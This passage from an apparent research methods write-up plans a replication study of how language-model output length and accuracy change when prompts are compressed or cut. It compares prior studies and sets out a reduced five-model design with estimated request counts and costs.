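Refusals belong in this list because they are short. In the audit by Lukauskas, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer at most 0.7% of the questions when it had the full passage but 9–31% when it had none, depending on the language. GPT-5.4-mini answered regardless. In a study of length, the output of a model that often declines or asks what is missing would look stable or even shorter. A customer might prefer such a reply to a long guess, but the average length alone can't show whether the model declined, asked or guessed.

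The experimenter should also publish the length and stop reason of every output, so that readers can check the table.

### How existing studies compare

| Study | Models | Companies | Outputs or requests | Main limitation for this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's second study | 3 | 3 | 5,400 | Low cap, few models |
| *CAVEWOMAN* | 8 | 5 | More than 900,000 | Cap fell with compression |
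| Lukauskas | 11 | 10 | About 258,000 | Measured accuracy, not length |
| The design above | 10 | 7 | 14,600 | Few prompts of each kind |

Lukauskas comes closest to this design. Every model answered questions from the same parallel set at temperature 0. To save money, the audit ran all conditions on two models, with 300 questions per language, and a reduced set of conditions on the other nine, with 150 questions. This is a sensible use of a limited budget for testing whether a result carries over.

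When the compressor kept half the text, the average gap between English and the other languages was between 0.26 and 0.40 in all eleven models, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.22 to 0.45 for a twelfth. This finding carries over between providers, and the interval is narrow enough to be useful. When the compressor kept only a third, the gaps ranged from −0.13 to 0.43, and the prediction interval widens to −0.10 to 0.64. In that case, even eleven models are too few to tell whether the next one will show the gap. Some of the extra spread is noise, especially for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, whose accuracy depended little on the passages to begin with.

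The results at one half may be consistent because the compressor removes information before any model reads the text, and no model can recover it. The four models from Chinese companies had the largest gaps in Chinese, although their training probably included far more Chinese text. Output length, however, depends on how each model responds to the damaged prompt, so there is less reason to expect similar results.

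Lukauskas also released the raw outputs, so someone could measure their lengths without sending new requests. The prompts asked for only one letter, but some open-weight models wrote out their reasoning first. The outputs would show whether those models wrote more when the passage was damaged.

In psychology, *Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 125 groups from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the effects appeared again in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15. First reports of striking effects are often overestimates, so a replication of Johnson's finding should be large enough to detect an increase much smaller than 38-fold.

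The groups of people mostly gave similar results. Only 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly between groups, and most of those were among the largest effects. Task order made very little difference. Either result may fail to hold for language models, because Johnson's models differed widely and a provider can update a service in the middle of a study.

### A version for a small budget

A reduced version could test five models from five companies on 20 prompts, using matched settings and only the full and cut conditions. The models should include DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. With two repeats, this would take 400 requests and cost about $9 at an average of 1,500 tokens, or no more than about $100 if every output reached the cap.

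This version can still show whether outputs expand in each named model. It can also detect when one model's outputs expand about 1.7 times as much as another's, so it is more than sensitive enough to check for an eightfold difference. If outputs expand in all five models, and the five are a fair sample, most models probably show the effect.

This design can't usefully estimate the typical ratio, because the confidence interval would run from about a quarter of the estimate to four times it. Without the default arm, the results don't describe what customers get when they leave the settings alone. Without the uninstructed condition, nobody can tell whether the lost task or the lost instruction causes the extra text. Testing on a single date can't reveal changes in a service, and 20 prompts can't establish that a model never produces runaways.

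Any leftover money should go toward testing more models. Testing eight models instead of five raises the number of requests from 400 to 640 and narrows the interval for the typical ratio from a factor of four either way to a factor of about 2.5. Using the same 640 requests to test the original five models on 32 prompts would barely narrow the interval.
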